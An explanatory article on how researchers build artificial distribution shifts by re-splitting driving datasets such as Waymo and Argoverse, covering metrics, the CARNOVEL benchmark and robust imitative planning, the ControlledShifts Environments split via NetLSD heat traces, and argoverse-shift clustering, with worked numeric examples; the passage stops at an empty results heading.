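# Artificial distribution shifts in driving datasets: how they are built and what they show about generalisation

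## What is an artificial distribution shift in driving data?

An artificial distribution shift is a difference between training and test data that researchers create deliberately through the way they split an existing dataset. In research on self-driving vehicles, researchers use these splits to measure how well a model performs on traffic unlike the traffic it was trained on. For example, a model might be trained on straight roads and gentle bends, then tested only on roundabouts.

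The models do either trajectory prediction or planning. Trajectory prediction forecasts the future positions of agents (vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists) from their recent motion and a map of the road. Planning chooses the path of the ego vehicle, which is the vehicle that recorded the data or that the planner controls. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) describes the difference as being between what other agents will do and what the ego vehicle should do. Predictors therefore usually output several candidate futures, while learned planners often output just one. The two jobs overlap because engineers frequently turn a predictor into a planner by using its forecast for the ego vehicle as the decision.

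### Scenarios, models and scores

Both kinds of model learn from scenarios, which are short recorded stretches of traffic. A typical source is the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which much of the work on artificial shifts uses. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes its scenarios as 9.1 seconds long and sampled ten times per second, giving ten past states, one current state and eighty future states for every agent. Each state gives the agent's position, size, heading and velocity. The map holds lane centres and boundaries, road edges, stop signs, crosswalks, speed bumps and traffic light states. Each scenario also lists up to eight agents whose future the model must predict, and the selection favours agents that do not simply continue straight at constant speed.

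During training, the model receives the past and current states and the map, and it outputs several candidate trajectories, often six, each with a confidence value. A loss function measures how far the candidates are from the agent's actual trajectory, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce that distance. Researchers use a separate validation set to monitor the model and choose its settings, and a test set for the final score.

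Most scores are distances in metres. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between predicted and recorded positions over all future time steps. Final displacement error (FDE) is that distance at the last step only. If ŝₜ is the predicted position at step t, sₜ the recorded one and T the number of steps, then ADE = (1/T) Σₜ ‖ŝₜ − sₜ‖ and FDE = ‖ŝ_T − s_T‖. Suppose a car drives straight ahead at 10 metres per second and a model predicts two possible paths for the car's next three seconds. Positions are in metres, forward and to the left.

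| Time | Recorded | Candidate A | Error of A | Candidate B | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | (10, 0) | (7, 0) | 3 m | (10, 0) | 0 m |
| 2 s | (20, 0) | (18, 0) | 2 m | (20, 1) | 1 m |
| 3 s | (30, 0) | (29, 0) | 1 m | (30, 2) | 2 m |

Candidate A has an ADE of 2 m and an FDE of 1 m; candidate B has an ADE of 1 m and an FDE of 2 m. Papers normally report only the best candidate, as minADE and minFDE. Here minFDE is 1 m, from candidate A, but minADE depends on the definition. Ettinger and colleagues take the smallest average error over all candidates, which gives 1 m. Wang and colleagues pick the candidate with the best endpoint and then average its errors, which gives 2 m. Readers may need to check which definition each paper uses before comparing scores.

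The miss rate is the share of cases in which no candidate comes close enough to the recorded future. The simplest version counts a case as a miss if even the best endpoint is more than 2 m off. If the best endpoint errors for five agents are 0.5, 1, 1.8, 3 and 6 m, two are misses and the miss rate is 40%. Waymo sets separate limits along and across the agent's heading, and these grow with time and with the agent's speed. At eight seconds, a fast vehicle's endpoint may be 6 m off lengthwise and 3 m sideways, and a very slow one's may be off by half as much.

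Collision rate is the least settled of these measures. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) counts a collision when a predicted trajectory comes within a set distance of another agent's recorded trajectory, 0.25 m in its results. If the example also included a cyclist recorded at (30, 2.2) at three seconds, candidate B would end 0.2 m from the cyclist and the case would count as a collision. Waymo's equivalent, the overlap rate, uses only the candidate with the highest confidence and is based on whether the outlines of the road users overlap. If the model had put more confidence in candidate A, there would be no overlap under Waymo's rule, because A stays more than two metres to the cyclist's right.

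### What a random split leaves untested

Test data is usually a random part of the dataset that is set aside. This is a uniform split, because the training and test data then have the same distribution. Waymo's standard split is similar. Ettinger and colleagues combined the date of each recording with the vehicle's identity number, applied a hash function (which turns text into a number with no visible pattern), and divided the resulting values into 70% training, 15% validation and 15% test. Everything that one vehicle recorded on one day is therefore in the same part, so neighbouring moments of a single drive don't appear in both the training and test data.

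The rule is a sensible precaution, but it ignores where a scene took place, what the road looked like and how the agents behaved. The dataset holds 574 hours of driving on 1,750 km of distinct road in six US cities. Even at an assumed average of 20 km/h, 574 hours come to about 11,500 km, so the vehicles must have covered many stretches several times, on different days. The test set therefore contains largely the same streets, junction types and manoeuvres as the training set, in about the same proportions. Waymo chose recordings with interesting interactions, such as merges and unprotected turns, so these are more common than in everyday traffic, but this is equally true of the training, validation and test sets.

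A low test error on such a split shows that the model can handle new moments in familiar kinds of scene, but gives little evidence about unfamiliar kinds. When Navarro and colleagues randomly split about 45,000 Waymo scenarios, the minFDE of five models rose by an average of only 0.57% between validation and test. Two samples of the same traffic should give similar errors, whether or not the models would perform well elsewhere.

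Overlap between training and test locations can also inflate test scores. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found that 89.6% of the test scenes in NAVSIM, a planning benchmark recorded in four cities, lie within 4 m of a training scene. They trained each planner once on the original split and once on a split into separate regions, then compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. On a composite score that reflects road exits, collisions and progress, the three sensor-based planners scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower after training on the regional split, and a baseline without sensors scored 1.5 points lower. For one of the sensor-based planners, the gap was 6.9 points at places that a training drive in the original split had passed and 0.7 points elsewhere. These planners have to infer the road from sensor data, so memorising a street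 helps them directly. A trajectory predictor receives the map as input and has less to memorise, so the effect may well be smaller for it.

### Collecting, simulating or re-splitting

Researchers can obtain test data that differ from the training data by recording somewhere else. The test set of the Shifts dataset, for example, includes two cities absent from training, Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv, along with rain, sleet and snow. De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026) used it in *Forecasting the Past*. Such recordings provide the most direct evidence available for questions about new cities, but they are expensive. Ye, Zhou and Wang (2023), in *Improving the Generalizability of Trajectory Prediction Models with Frenét-Based Domain Normalization*, consider it unaffordable to collect enough data in every kind of scene. Waiting for rare dangerous events on public roads also puts other people at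 risk. Finally, a recording from elsewhere may differ in weather, road design, driving habits, sensors and labelling all at once, so a rise in error has no single obvious cause.

Data from a new place does not necessarily contain new kinds of situations. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026), which introduces the KITScenes dataset, describes training, validation and test sets that come from separate geographic areas but have similar distributions of speed, curvature and number of stops. The test set therefore measures how a model performs on new streets under driving conditions similar to those in its training data.

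Simulation avoids the danger and much of the cost. A simulator can produce any number of near-collisions on any road. But simulated agents do not behave quite like people, and simulated physics is approximate. Researchers call this discrepancy the simulation-to-real gap. Because of it, a predictor may fail on a simulated swerve because the swerve is implausible, not because the predictor is weak.

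The remaining option is to re-split recordings that already exist. De Vita and colleagues also did this, removing certain manoeuvres from the training part of another dataset, Argoverse 1, and using them as the unfamiliar test cases. Re-splitting needs no new data, and it keeps the recorded behaviour of real road users. The sensors, labelling method and file format are the same on both sides of the split, so they cannot explain a rise in error. Several splits of one dataset are also easier to compare than several datasets. However, features of a scene tend to occur together: cars usually take sharp bends slowly, so a test set of sharp bends is also mostly a test set of slow cars. Navarro and colleagues' claim that the induced shift is the only variation therefore holds for the recording process but is too strong for the traffic.

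Re-splitting a dataset can only test for things the dataset contains. Waymo's data comes from six US cities, so no split of it will include left-hand traffic, and a dataset with almost no crashes cannot supply a test set of crashes. Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2023) acknowledge this limit in *SafeShift* and use the most safety-relevant recorded scenes as a stand-in for the rare events they would like to test.

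### A characterisation function and a splitting function

Every re-split involves deciding how to describe each scenario and which set to put it in, and Navarro and colleagues define a function for each decision. A characterisation function c takes a scenario s and returns a description e = c(s), which may be a number, a label or a vector. A splitting function f then uses this description to assign the scenario to one of two sets, based on how it compares with the whole dataset. The seen set supplies the training and validation data, and the held-out set supplies the test data. The choice of c determines which property of the scenarios the test examines, while f determines how much of the dataset is held out and from which part of the range.

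In this example, c returns the sharpest road curvature in each of ten invented scenes, where curvature is 1 divided by the radius of the bend. The table compares one possible random draw of two test scenes with a rule f that holds out the two scenes with the highest values.

| Scene | Curvature (per metre) | Radius of bend | Random split | Top two held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.000 | straight | seen | seen |
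| B | 0.001 | 1,000 m | seen | seen |
| C | 0.002 | 500 m | test | seen |
| D | 0.004 | 250 m | seen | seen |
| E | 0.005 | 200 m | seen | seen |
| F | 0.008 | 125 m | seen | seen |
| G | 0.010 | 100 m | seen | seen |
| H | 0.020 | 50 m | test | seen |
| I | 0.050 | 20 m | seen | held out |
| J | 0.100 | 10 m | seen | held out |

In this random draw, the model trains on the two tightest bends, I and J, and is tested on a nearly straight road and a moderate bend. Of the 45 possible pairs of test scenes, 44 leave at least one of the two tightest bends in the seen set. With tens of thousands of scenes instead of ten, the seen and test sets would have almost the same average curvature.

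Under the uneven split, average curvature is 0.006 in the seen set and 0.075 in the held-out set, about 12 times as high, and the two ranges do not overlap. The tightest bend in the seen set has a radius of 50 m. To do well on held-out scenes I and J, a model must apply what it learned on gentle bends to much tighter ones. Researchers would next divide the eight seen scenes at random into training and validation sets, train the model on the training set, and measure the generalisation gap, which is the change in error from the validation set to the held-out set. If minFDE is 2.0 m on the validation set and 2.5 m on the held-out set, the gap is 0.5 m, or 25%.

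The rule could instead hold out A and B, the two straightest scenes. That would also be a distribution shift, but the model might find it easy, because driving straight is about the simplest future to predict. A validation set can also be hard without a distribution shift. Alongside its standard validation set, Waymo provides an interactive one, which concentrates on pairs of agents that influence each other. It is clearly harder, as a simple neural network's predictions for vehicles overlapped another road user in 36.3% of cases, against 27.9% in the standard set. But the training data include windows from the same interactive phase of each recording, so the model has trained on scenes of this kind, and a higher error on the interactive set does not show that they are unfamiliar.

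### Covariate shift and conditional shift

A division of this sort can produce a covariate shift or a conditional shift. In a covariate shift, the model's inputs (the past motion and the map) change, but their relationship to the future it has to predict stays the same. For example, the test roads bend more sharply, but drivers respond to a given bend as they did in the training data. In a conditional shift, the future changes given the same inputs. For example, two cars approach identical crossings in an identical way, but the driver in the training data yields and the driver in the test data goes first. Adding more bends to the training data would help with a covariate shift but not with a conditional shift, because in the second case the model has learned a rule that no longer holds.

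Terms for distribution shifts vary between papers. Wang and colleagues use "concept shift" for a change in the mapping from input to output, and *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) treats "conditional distribution shift" as the same thing. *TAFFY* (2026), a paper on models for tabular data, instead uses "conditional shift" for a change in the inputs given the outcome.

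The kind of shift a re-split produces depends on what c is computed from. If c uses only the model's inputs, as road curvature does, the split selects scenes by X alone and leaves the link between X and Y unchanged, at least wherever both sets contain similar inputs. If c also uses the recorded future, the split can create a conditional shift even though no driver behaved differently. For example, 100 cars might approach a junction in exactly the same way, with 30 turning left and 70 going straight. If the left turns are held out, the training set contains only cars that go straight from this position, and the held-out set contains only cars that turn left. A model that had learned the training data perfectly would give the left turn zero probability.

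When the two sides of a split do not overlap, as in the curvature split above, it can be impossible to say how much covariate shift and how much conditional shift is present. Asking whether the future has changed "given the same inputs" presupposes that the same inputs occur on both sides. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows formally that where test inputs fall outside the range of the training inputs, the training distribution does not determine what the outcome would have been, and the size of a conditional shift is not well defined. For example, no scene in the seen set has a 10 m bend, so the seen set has no data on how drivers there take one.

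### Three bases for splitting

Published splits differ mainly in which property of a scene they are based on. In the CARNOVEL benchmark (2020), Filos and colleagues split by road layout, testing planners on layouts missing from their training data. For argoverse-shift, Ye and colleagues split by statistical similarity. They cluster scenes by numerical features of their trajectories and maps, treat each cluster as a domain (a group of scenes with its own distribution), and hold out whole clusters. Stoler and colleagues split by safety relevance. They score how close each scene came, or could have come, to a conflict between road users, and hold out the highest-scoring scenes. Road layout is part of a model's input, but a safety score also depends on what the agents did afterwards, so splitting by it can introduce a conditional shift as well as a covariate one.

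## How do researchers hold out unfamiliar road layouts?

The oldest of these splits is based on road layout. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020), Filos, Tigas and colleagues built CARNOVEL to test planners in CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving. CARNOVEL divides the simulator's roads rather than a set of recordings. Planners learn from driving in one town, Town01, and are then tested on kinds of road that Town01 doesn't have.

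CARLA already had a public challenge, which varied the weather, the traffic density and the start and end points of each drive. But planners could train on the same scenarios they were later tested on, and two of the best planners, trained in Town01, completed almost 100% of the drives in a second town. Filos and colleagues also tested their planner on nuScenes, a dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore, but they had to use its official split, so they could not tell whether the test scenes were unfamiliar.

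### What CARNOVEL holds out

The benchmark has 27 routes in four groups. Seven routes contain turns that are not right-angled, four contain hills, five contain roundabouts, and eleven run through a busy town. Judging by its name, the last group tests traffic at least as much as road layout. Each planner makes 270 attempts, ten per route, each from a randomised starting state.

For the training data, the simulator recorded the movements and surroundings of CARLA's autopilot, a rule-based driving program, as it drove around Town01. Every planner in the comparison learned to imitate what the autopilot did in each situation. The autopilot drove without noise added to its controls, so the recordings probably contain few examples of a car getting back on course after a mistake.

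The test is closed-loop, meaning that the planner drives the simulated car and each decision changes what it faces next. For example, turning into a roundabout slightly late makes the next decision harder. In the open-loop tests described so far, a model's output has no effect on the scene. The main score is the success rate, the share of drives that reach the destination without an infraction (an accident or a breach of the traffic rules). A second score counts infractions per kilometre.

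### How robust imitative planning works

Filos and colleagues proposed a planner, robust imitative planning (RIP), along with the benchmark. It addresses a weakness of imitation learning, which is that a model trained only on Town01 will still produce a definite plan at a roundabout, with no sign that the plan is unreliable. Several models trained on the same data, however, tend to produce similar plans where the data determine what to do and different plans where they don't. RIP uses this disagreement both to choose a path and to recognise unfamiliar scenes.

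The building block is a neural network that estimates how likely the autopilot would be to drive a given path in a given scene. If x is the scene, as recorded by a laser scanner, and y is a path made up of positions s₁, …, s_T, the network computes

q(y | x) = Πₜ N(sₜ; μₜ, Σₜ).

Here N is a normal distribution, and the network computes its mean μₜ and covariance Σₜ from the scene and the positions before t. A path scores highly if each step is close to where the autopilot would probably have gone next. RIP trains several such networks, called an ensemble. Each network starts from different random parameters and trains on its own random resample of the recordings.

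To drive, RIP adds a term for how close the path ends to the next goal location G, which a navigation system supplies, and looks for the path with the best combined score:

y* = argmax_y ⊕ₖ [log qₖ(y | x) + log p(G | y)].

The symbol ⊕ₖ stands for the rule that combines the networks' scores into one. The worst-case rule takes the lowest score, so a path is chosen only if every network scores it reasonably well. The mean rule averages the log scores. For comparison, Filos and colleagues also tried a best-case rule, which takes the highest score, and a deep imitative model, an earlier planner that uses a single network of the same kind.

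In an example from Filos and colleagues, three networks score three paths. Paths A and B would end in a crash, and path C is safe. The last two columns, which are not in the original, show the geometric mean of the scores, which ranks the paths in the same order as the mean of the logs, and the variance of the logs.

| Path | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Worst score | Geometric mean | Variance of logs |
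|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (crash) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| B (crash) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| C (safe) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.11 |

A car that relied only on network 1 would take path A, and a car that relied only on network 2 would take path B. The worst-case and mean rules both select C. The best-case rule leaves A and C tied, because each gets 0.6 from one network.

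There are infinitely many possible paths, so RIP starts with a random one and repeatedly shifts its points in the direction that raises the combined score. The sample code in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020), a plain-language account by OATML, the Oxford group that led the work, uses eight-point paths and shifts them twenty times. A separate controller then turns the path into steering, throttle and braking.

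Filos and colleagues also tried restricting RIP to 64 typical paths, which they chose by grouping the autopilot's paths in the training data. This was 20 times faster and worked equally well in familiar scenes, but it performed noticeably worse in unfamiliar ones. This is probably because none of the paths from Town01 fits a roundabout.

### Results on CARNOVEL

The table gives success rates in per cent. Conditional imitation learning and learning by cheating were existing planners. Learning by cheating has two versions, a planner that drives from camera images and the teacher it learned from, which receives the simulator's exact record of the scene.

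| Planner | Odd-angled turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional imitation learning | 65.7 | 60.0 | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Learning by cheating (camera) | 0.0 | 50.0 | 8.0 | 20.0 |
| Learning by cheating (teacher) | 2.9 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 65.5 |
| Deep imitative model | 74.3 | 70.0 | 20.0 | 47.1 |
| RIP, best case | 68.6 | 75.0 | 6.0 | 50.9 |
| RIP, mean | 84.3 | 97.5 | 38.0 | 64.5 |
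| RIP, worst case | 87.1 | 87.5 | 42.0 | 62.7 |

The camera version of learning by cheating and the deep imitative model, the two planners that had almost solved the older challenge, completed 8% and 20% of drives at roundabouts. The paper describes both figures as "almost 0%", which exaggerates a little, but the drop is still very large. Near-perfect scores in a second town were almost no guide to how the planners would perform on roads of a different shape.

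The comparison between RIP and the deep imitative model is more informative than the comparison with the other planners, because some of those receive different sensor data. RIP with the worst-case rule did better than the deep imitative model in all four groups, and its success rate at roundabouts was about twice as high (42.0 against 20.0). The samples are small, though. Based on the published standard errors, the difference at roundabouts is about twice its own standard error. The difference for odd-angled turns (87.1 against 74.3) is smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be chance.

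RIP's improvement comes from rejecting paths to which some of its networks assign a low probability. The version with the best-case rule also uses several networks, but it completed only 6% of drives at roundabouts, fewer than the single network, so having an ensemble is not enough.

Filos and colleagues conclude that RIP consistently outperforms existing methods. In the busy town, however, the teacher from Learning by Cheating completed 65.5% of the drives, slightly more than RIP, using information that no real car would have. Infractions per kilometre can also be misleading. On odd-angled turns, the same teacher had the lowest infraction rate of any planner but completed only 3% of the drives. Its rate was low because it drove about twice as far per attempt as RIP, mostly without arriving.

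On nuScenes, where the planners' output was compared with recorded human driving, RIP with the worst-case rule had an ADE of 3.29 m in Boston and 3.43 m in Singapore, against 3.64 m and 3.82 m for the deep imitative model. RIP's error was therefore about 10% lower on test scenes that may not have been unfamiliar, which suggests that some of its advantage on CARNOVEL comes from general accuracy rather than robustness to new layouts. The published CARNOVEL tables don't include each planner's success rate on held-back drives in Town01, which could have separated the two effects.

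Some later work has used the benchmark. For example, *Distribution-aware Goal Prediction and Conformant Model-based Planning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2022) tested a camera-based planner on it, with RIP and the deep imitative model as baselines.

### Recognising an unfamiliar scene and asking for help

RIP treats a scene as unfamiliar when its networks disagree about the chosen path. The measure is the variance of their log scores,

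u(y) = Varₖ [log qₖ(y | x)],

which is the last column of the example above. To check whether it gives useful warning, Filos and colleagues collected 50 crashes for each planner and looked at its uncertainty four seconds earlier. They found that RIP's variance was a useful warning sign. The deep imitative model has no second network to disagree with, so they used its own score for the path instead, and this did not predict crashes. A single network can be confident and wrong, as network 1 was about path A.

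The variance captures only what OATML calls epistemic uncertainty, which more training data would reduce. It should stay low at an ordinary junction where the autopilot sometimes turned left and sometimes right, because all the networks will have learned that both turns are possible. Their predictions will be similar even though the car's direction is uncertain.

The adaptive version, AdaRIP, hands control to an expert driver whenever u(y*) exceeds a threshold. It records what the expert does and updates its networks with the new example before continuing. Filos and colleagues used validation data to set the threshold so that the planner would miss only a chosen share of dangerous cases. In their experiments, the expert was again CARLA's autopilot.

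Filos and colleagues ran AdaRIP on the tasks where RIP had done worst, and the success rate rose with the number of expert demonstrations. They plotted these results as curves and did not tabulate them, so there is no single figure to compare with the 42% at roundabouts. The results would not be directly comparable anyway, because once the planner has received demonstrations at a roundabout, roundabouts are part of its training data. The test then measures how fast the planner learns an unfamiliar layout instead of how well it copes with one. Filos and colleagues also acknowledge that AdaRIP needs many examples and is prone to forgetting what it learned before. OATML lists speed among the open questions, since running several networks may take too long when a decision is urgent.

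### Turning a road map into numbers

In a simulator, researchers can choose the test roads by hand. The recordings in the Waymo dataset come with maps but without labels such as "roundabout", and there are far too many to sort by eye. The Environments benchmark, one of three in the ControlledShifts suite, sorts them automatically. Its characterisation function turns each map into a list of numbers, and its splitting function groups the maps by these numbers and holds out whole groups.

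Navarro and colleagues first convert each map into a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by links (edges). The nodes might be places along the lanes, and the edges the connections between them. The team then describes the graph with NetLSD, a method that Tsitsulin, Mottin and colleagues (2018) developed to compare networks of any kind, from proteins to online communities.

NetLSD is based on an analogy with heat. Suppose heat starts at one node and spreads along the edges. After a time t, some of it is still at that node. The heat trace hₜ is the sum of this remaining heat over every possible starting node. Heat settles into its final pattern faster in a compact graph than along a long chain, so the way hₜ falls over time reflects the shape of the graph.

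The calculation begins with two matrices. The adjacency matrix A has a 1 for every pair of linked nodes and a 0 elsewhere, and D is a diagonal matrix with the number of links at each node. From these comes the normalised Laplacian

L = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2),

where I is the identity matrix. If λ₁, …, λₙ are the eigenvalues of L, the heat trace is

hₜ = Σⱼ exp(−tλⱼ).

A T-junction can be represented as a graph of four nodes, with a central node linked to the other three. The central node has three links and the others have one each, so L has 1s on the diagonal, −1/√3 ≈ −0.577 for each linked pair, and 0 everywhere else. Its eigenvalues are 0, 1, 1 and 2, which gives hₜ = 1 + 2e^(−t) + e^(−2t). At t = 1 this is 1 + 0.736 + 0.135 = 1.871.

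For comparison, the graph of a single road with four nodes in a row has the eigenvalues 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2. The graph of two unconnected roads, each with two linked nodes, has the eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2.

| Time t | T-junction | Single road | Two separate roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.628 | 3.631 | 3.637 |
| 1 | 1.871 | 1.965 | 2.271 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 1.007 | 2.000 |

At the start almost no heat has moved, and all three values are close to 4, the number of nodes. By t = 10 the heat has spread as far as it can, and the trace has settled at the number of unconnected pieces, which is one for the junction and the single road and two for the separate roads. Between these times, the values differ because the links are arranged differently. Heat takes a little longer to spread along the single road than across the junction because it has further to travel.

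Tsitsulin and colleagues compute hₜ at 250 times between 0.01 and 100 and treat the results as a vector. The distance between two graphs is the Euclidean distance between their vectors. With only the three times in the table, the junction and the single road are 0.09 apart, while the two separate roads are 1.04 from the single road and 1.08 from the junction. By this measure, a junction is much more similar to a straight road than either is to two unconnected parallel roads.

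That ranking may surprise a driver, but it arises because the heat trace depends only on which nodes are linked to which. Unless the edges carry extra information, a hairpin bend and a straight road with the same chain of nodes have identical heat traces, even though a model trained on one could easily fail on the other. Environments therefore tests unfamiliar connections between roads, but does not directly test unfamiliar curves, gradients or lane widths.

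Map size can also matter. At small t the raw trace is close to the number of nodes, so a large map will differ from a small one regardless of their shapes. Tsitsulin and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the trace of a reference graph with the same number of nodes. Navarro and colleagues say they chose NetLSD partly for its independence from size, but they don't specify whether they applied this correction.

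### From heat traces to a held-out set

The next step is agglomerative clustering. The algorithm treats every map as a cluster of its own, merges the two most similar clusters, and repeats this until the desired number remains, which is ten for Environments. Navarro and colleagues then use the silhouette score to decide which of the ten to hold out. For one map, let a be its average distance to the other maps in its cluster, and b its average distance to the maps in the nearest other cluster. Its silhouette score is

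s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

If a map is on average 1 unit from the other maps in its cluster and 4 units from those in the nearest other cluster, it scores (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75. If the average distance within its own cluster is 3 instead, it scores only 0.25. A cluster has a high score overall when its maps are very similar to each other and clearly different from the maps in other clusters.

The clusters with the highest scores are held out as the test set. The border between the training and test sets then falls where there are few maps, so the test set contains few borderline cases. But a high score does not mean that the layouts are rare or hard to drive on. Choosing clusters this way also favours test sets with little variety, since looser clusters score lower.

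Here the rule selected maps that Navarro and colleagues describe as sparse and weakly connected, with long parallel corridors and mostly straight driving. One example is a fast, straight road with few crossing points. The seen set contains the dense maps, which have multi-lane junctions, wide avenues and parking areas. The four-node example suggests why corridors might stand out so clearly. If parallel roads do not connect within the recorded area, the heat trace stays higher at large t than for any connected map.

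### The common experiment

All three ControlledShifts benchmarks use the same design. The other two hold out scenes with many irrelevant road users and scenes with high safety relevance. Navarro and colleagues took about 45,000 scenarios from the Waymo dataset and split them separately for each benchmark into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for the held-out test. A uniform split of the same scenarios serves as the control. The training sets of any two benchmarks have slightly more than half of their combined scenarios in common. The Environments test set and each of the other test sets have 8 or 9% of their combined scenarios in common, about what two independent random draws of this size would give.

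The researchers trained five models on each split. Four are transformers, neural networks that weigh the relevance of each part of their input to every other part: AutoBot (1.5 million parameters), SceneTransformer (7.6 million), Wayformer (15.1 million) and MTR (27.2 million, reduced from 60 million to save computing power). The fifth, a baseline called Naive with 0.6 million parameters, receives only the ego vehicle's past trajectory, with no information about the map or other road users. Each model outputs six candidate trajectories.

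Navarro and colleagues trained each model once per split and attribute all the differences they report to the induced shift. That is too strong, because training involves chance and a second run of the same model can turn out better or worse. Naive's minFDE was about 8 m on both the seen and held-out parts of Environments, which together make up the whole dataset. On the uniform split, which draws on the same scenarios, it was 10.6 m on validation data and 10.7 m on test data. The test scenes can't account for a difference of more than 2.5 m, so it must have arisen in training. The gap between validation and held-out error within a single run is more reliable, since both figures come from the same trained model, but it might also have been different in a second run.

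### Results on Environments

The table gives the minFDE on the seen validation set and on the held-out set, along with the change in collision rate.

| Model | Seen minFDE | Held-out minFDE | Change in minFDE | Change in collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 8.04 m | 7.68 m | −4.6% | −7.3% |
| AutoBot | 2.53 m | 3.46 m | +36.6% | −2.1% |
| SceneTransformer | 3.88 m | 4.56 m | +17.5% | −9.5% |
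| Wayformer | 2.72 m | 2.93 m | +8.0% | −0.1% |
| MTR | 3.24 m | 3.49 m | +7.6% | −7.9% |
| Mean of the changes | | | +13.0% | −5.4% |

The mean rise in minFDE of 13% is clearly larger than the 0.57% under the uniform split, but the rise varies widely between models. AutoBot, the smallest transformer, accounts for more than half of the mean rise, while minFDE rose by about 8% for each of the two largest models. The mean also includes Naive, which can't be affected by an unfamiliar map because it never receives one. The average rise for the four transformers alone is 17.4%.

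Naive's endpoint error fell on the held-out roads, presumably because a car's past motion predicts its path better in a straight corridor than on the approach to a junction. By this measure the held-out scenes are somewhat easier, yet every model that uses the map did worse on them. This fits the idea that the transformers had learned to rely on features of dense maps that are missing from sparse ones. However, Naive's miss rate rose by 6.7%, so the evidence is not entirely consistent.

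Speed may also explain some of the rise. Navarro and colleagues suggest that the held-out roads still require a model to predict braking and acceleration well, and mistakes about speed matter more on a fast road. If a model's estimate of a car's speed is off by 5%, its prediction after eight seconds is 4 m off at 10 metres per second and 10 m off at 25. Displacement errors in metres can therefore be larger on fast roads even when the model interprets the road layout correctly.

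Where few roads cross, a predicted path has fewer other vehicles to run into, and a prediction that is wrong by several metres along a lane may still hit nothing. The drop in the collision rate from 4.9% to 4.6% of cases therefore does not indicate that the models predicted more safely.

### From complex roads to simple ones

CARNOVEL and Environments both hold out road layouts, but CARNOVEL trains a planner in a simple town and tests it on more demanding roads, while Environments trains a predictor on complex roads and tests it on simpler ones. The test roads in CARNOVEL are also less familiar, since they include roundabouts and its training town, Town01, has none. The held-out maps in Environments differ from the training maps in having little besides straight lanes, which are already common in the complex Waymo maps used for training.

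A low error on Environments therefore does not show that a model can handle roundabouts or unusual junctions. A high error is more informative, since a model trained on multi-lane junctions might be expected to manage a straight road, and AutoBot's 37% rise suggests that such training does not guarantee this. Still, the effects measured in CARNOVEL and Environments are very different. In CARNOVEL, even the best planner committed an infraction or did not reach its destination on more than half of its drives at roundabouts. In Environments, the predicted endpoint was typically some tens of centimetres further from the recorded one.

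The direction of the shift results from the silhouette rule, which selects maps that are alike, regardless of their complexity. Navarro and colleagues could have held out the densest maps instead, using the same heat traces and ten clusters. That split would be closer to what CARNOVEL tests, with real rather than simulated traffic, but they did not include it in the suite.

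## How do clusters of trajectory and map statistics become test domains?

The Environments benchmark groups scenes by one property of their maps, while an older benchmark, argoverse-shift, uses a mixture of map and trajectory statistics. Ye and colleagues built argoverse-shift in 2023 because very few trajectory prediction datasets were already divided into domains. They didn't want to draw the boundaries by hand, which is slow and depends on personal judgement about questions such as where a straight road becomes a bend.

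They took 245,414 records from the Argoverse dataset. A model receives the first two seconds of each record and predicts the next three, whereas Waymo's task is to predict eight.

### From 21 features to ten domains

The characterisation function turns each record into a list of 21 numbers. Ye and colleagues name only a few: the lane's deflection angle (how much it changes direction), the differences between lane coordinates, and the lane boundary. Stoler and colleagues, who later rebuilt the scheme for *SafeShift*, also mention the bounds of the scenario and of the trajectories.

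Principal component analysis (PCA) then reduces the 21 numbers to two. Each record is a point in a space with 21 dimensions, and PCA finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, followed by the most spread-out direction at right angles to it. The position of a record along these two directions is its new description. If d is the original vector, d̄ the average over all records, and W a matrix whose two columns are the chosen directions, the result is

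d̂ = Wᵀ(d − d̄).

One number can represent several features with little loss of information when they rise and fall together. For example, a lane that turns sharply also extends far sideways.

The last step is k-means clustering, which divides the points into a chosen number of clusters, here ten. The algorithm starts with ten provisional centres and assigns every point to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its points and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Every round lowers, or at least does not raise, the total squared distance

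Σᵢ ‖d̂ᵢ − μ_c(i)‖²,

where μ_c(i) is the centre of the cluster that contains record i.

Suppose ten lanes have deflection angles of 0°, 10°, 20° and so on up to 90°, and k-means sorts them into two clusters. If it starts with centres at 0° and 90°, the five lanes from 0° to 40° join the first cluster and the rest join the second. The centres then move to the cluster means, 20° and 70°. The next round changes nothing, so the algorithm stops.

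Ye and colleagues treated each of their ten clusters as a domain, numbered from 0 to 9. They used the first seven for training and validation, in a ratio of 8 to 2, and held out the other three.

| Set | Domains | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0–6 | 143,202 | 58.35% |
| Validation | 0–6 | 35,800 | 14.59% |
| Test | 7–9 | 66,412 | 27.06% |

The three held-out domains average about 22,100 records each, and the seven seen domains about 25,600. The test set is therefore more than a quarter of the dataset rather than a few rare outliers. It would be ordinary traffic for a model trained on all of the records.

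### Results on argoverse-shift

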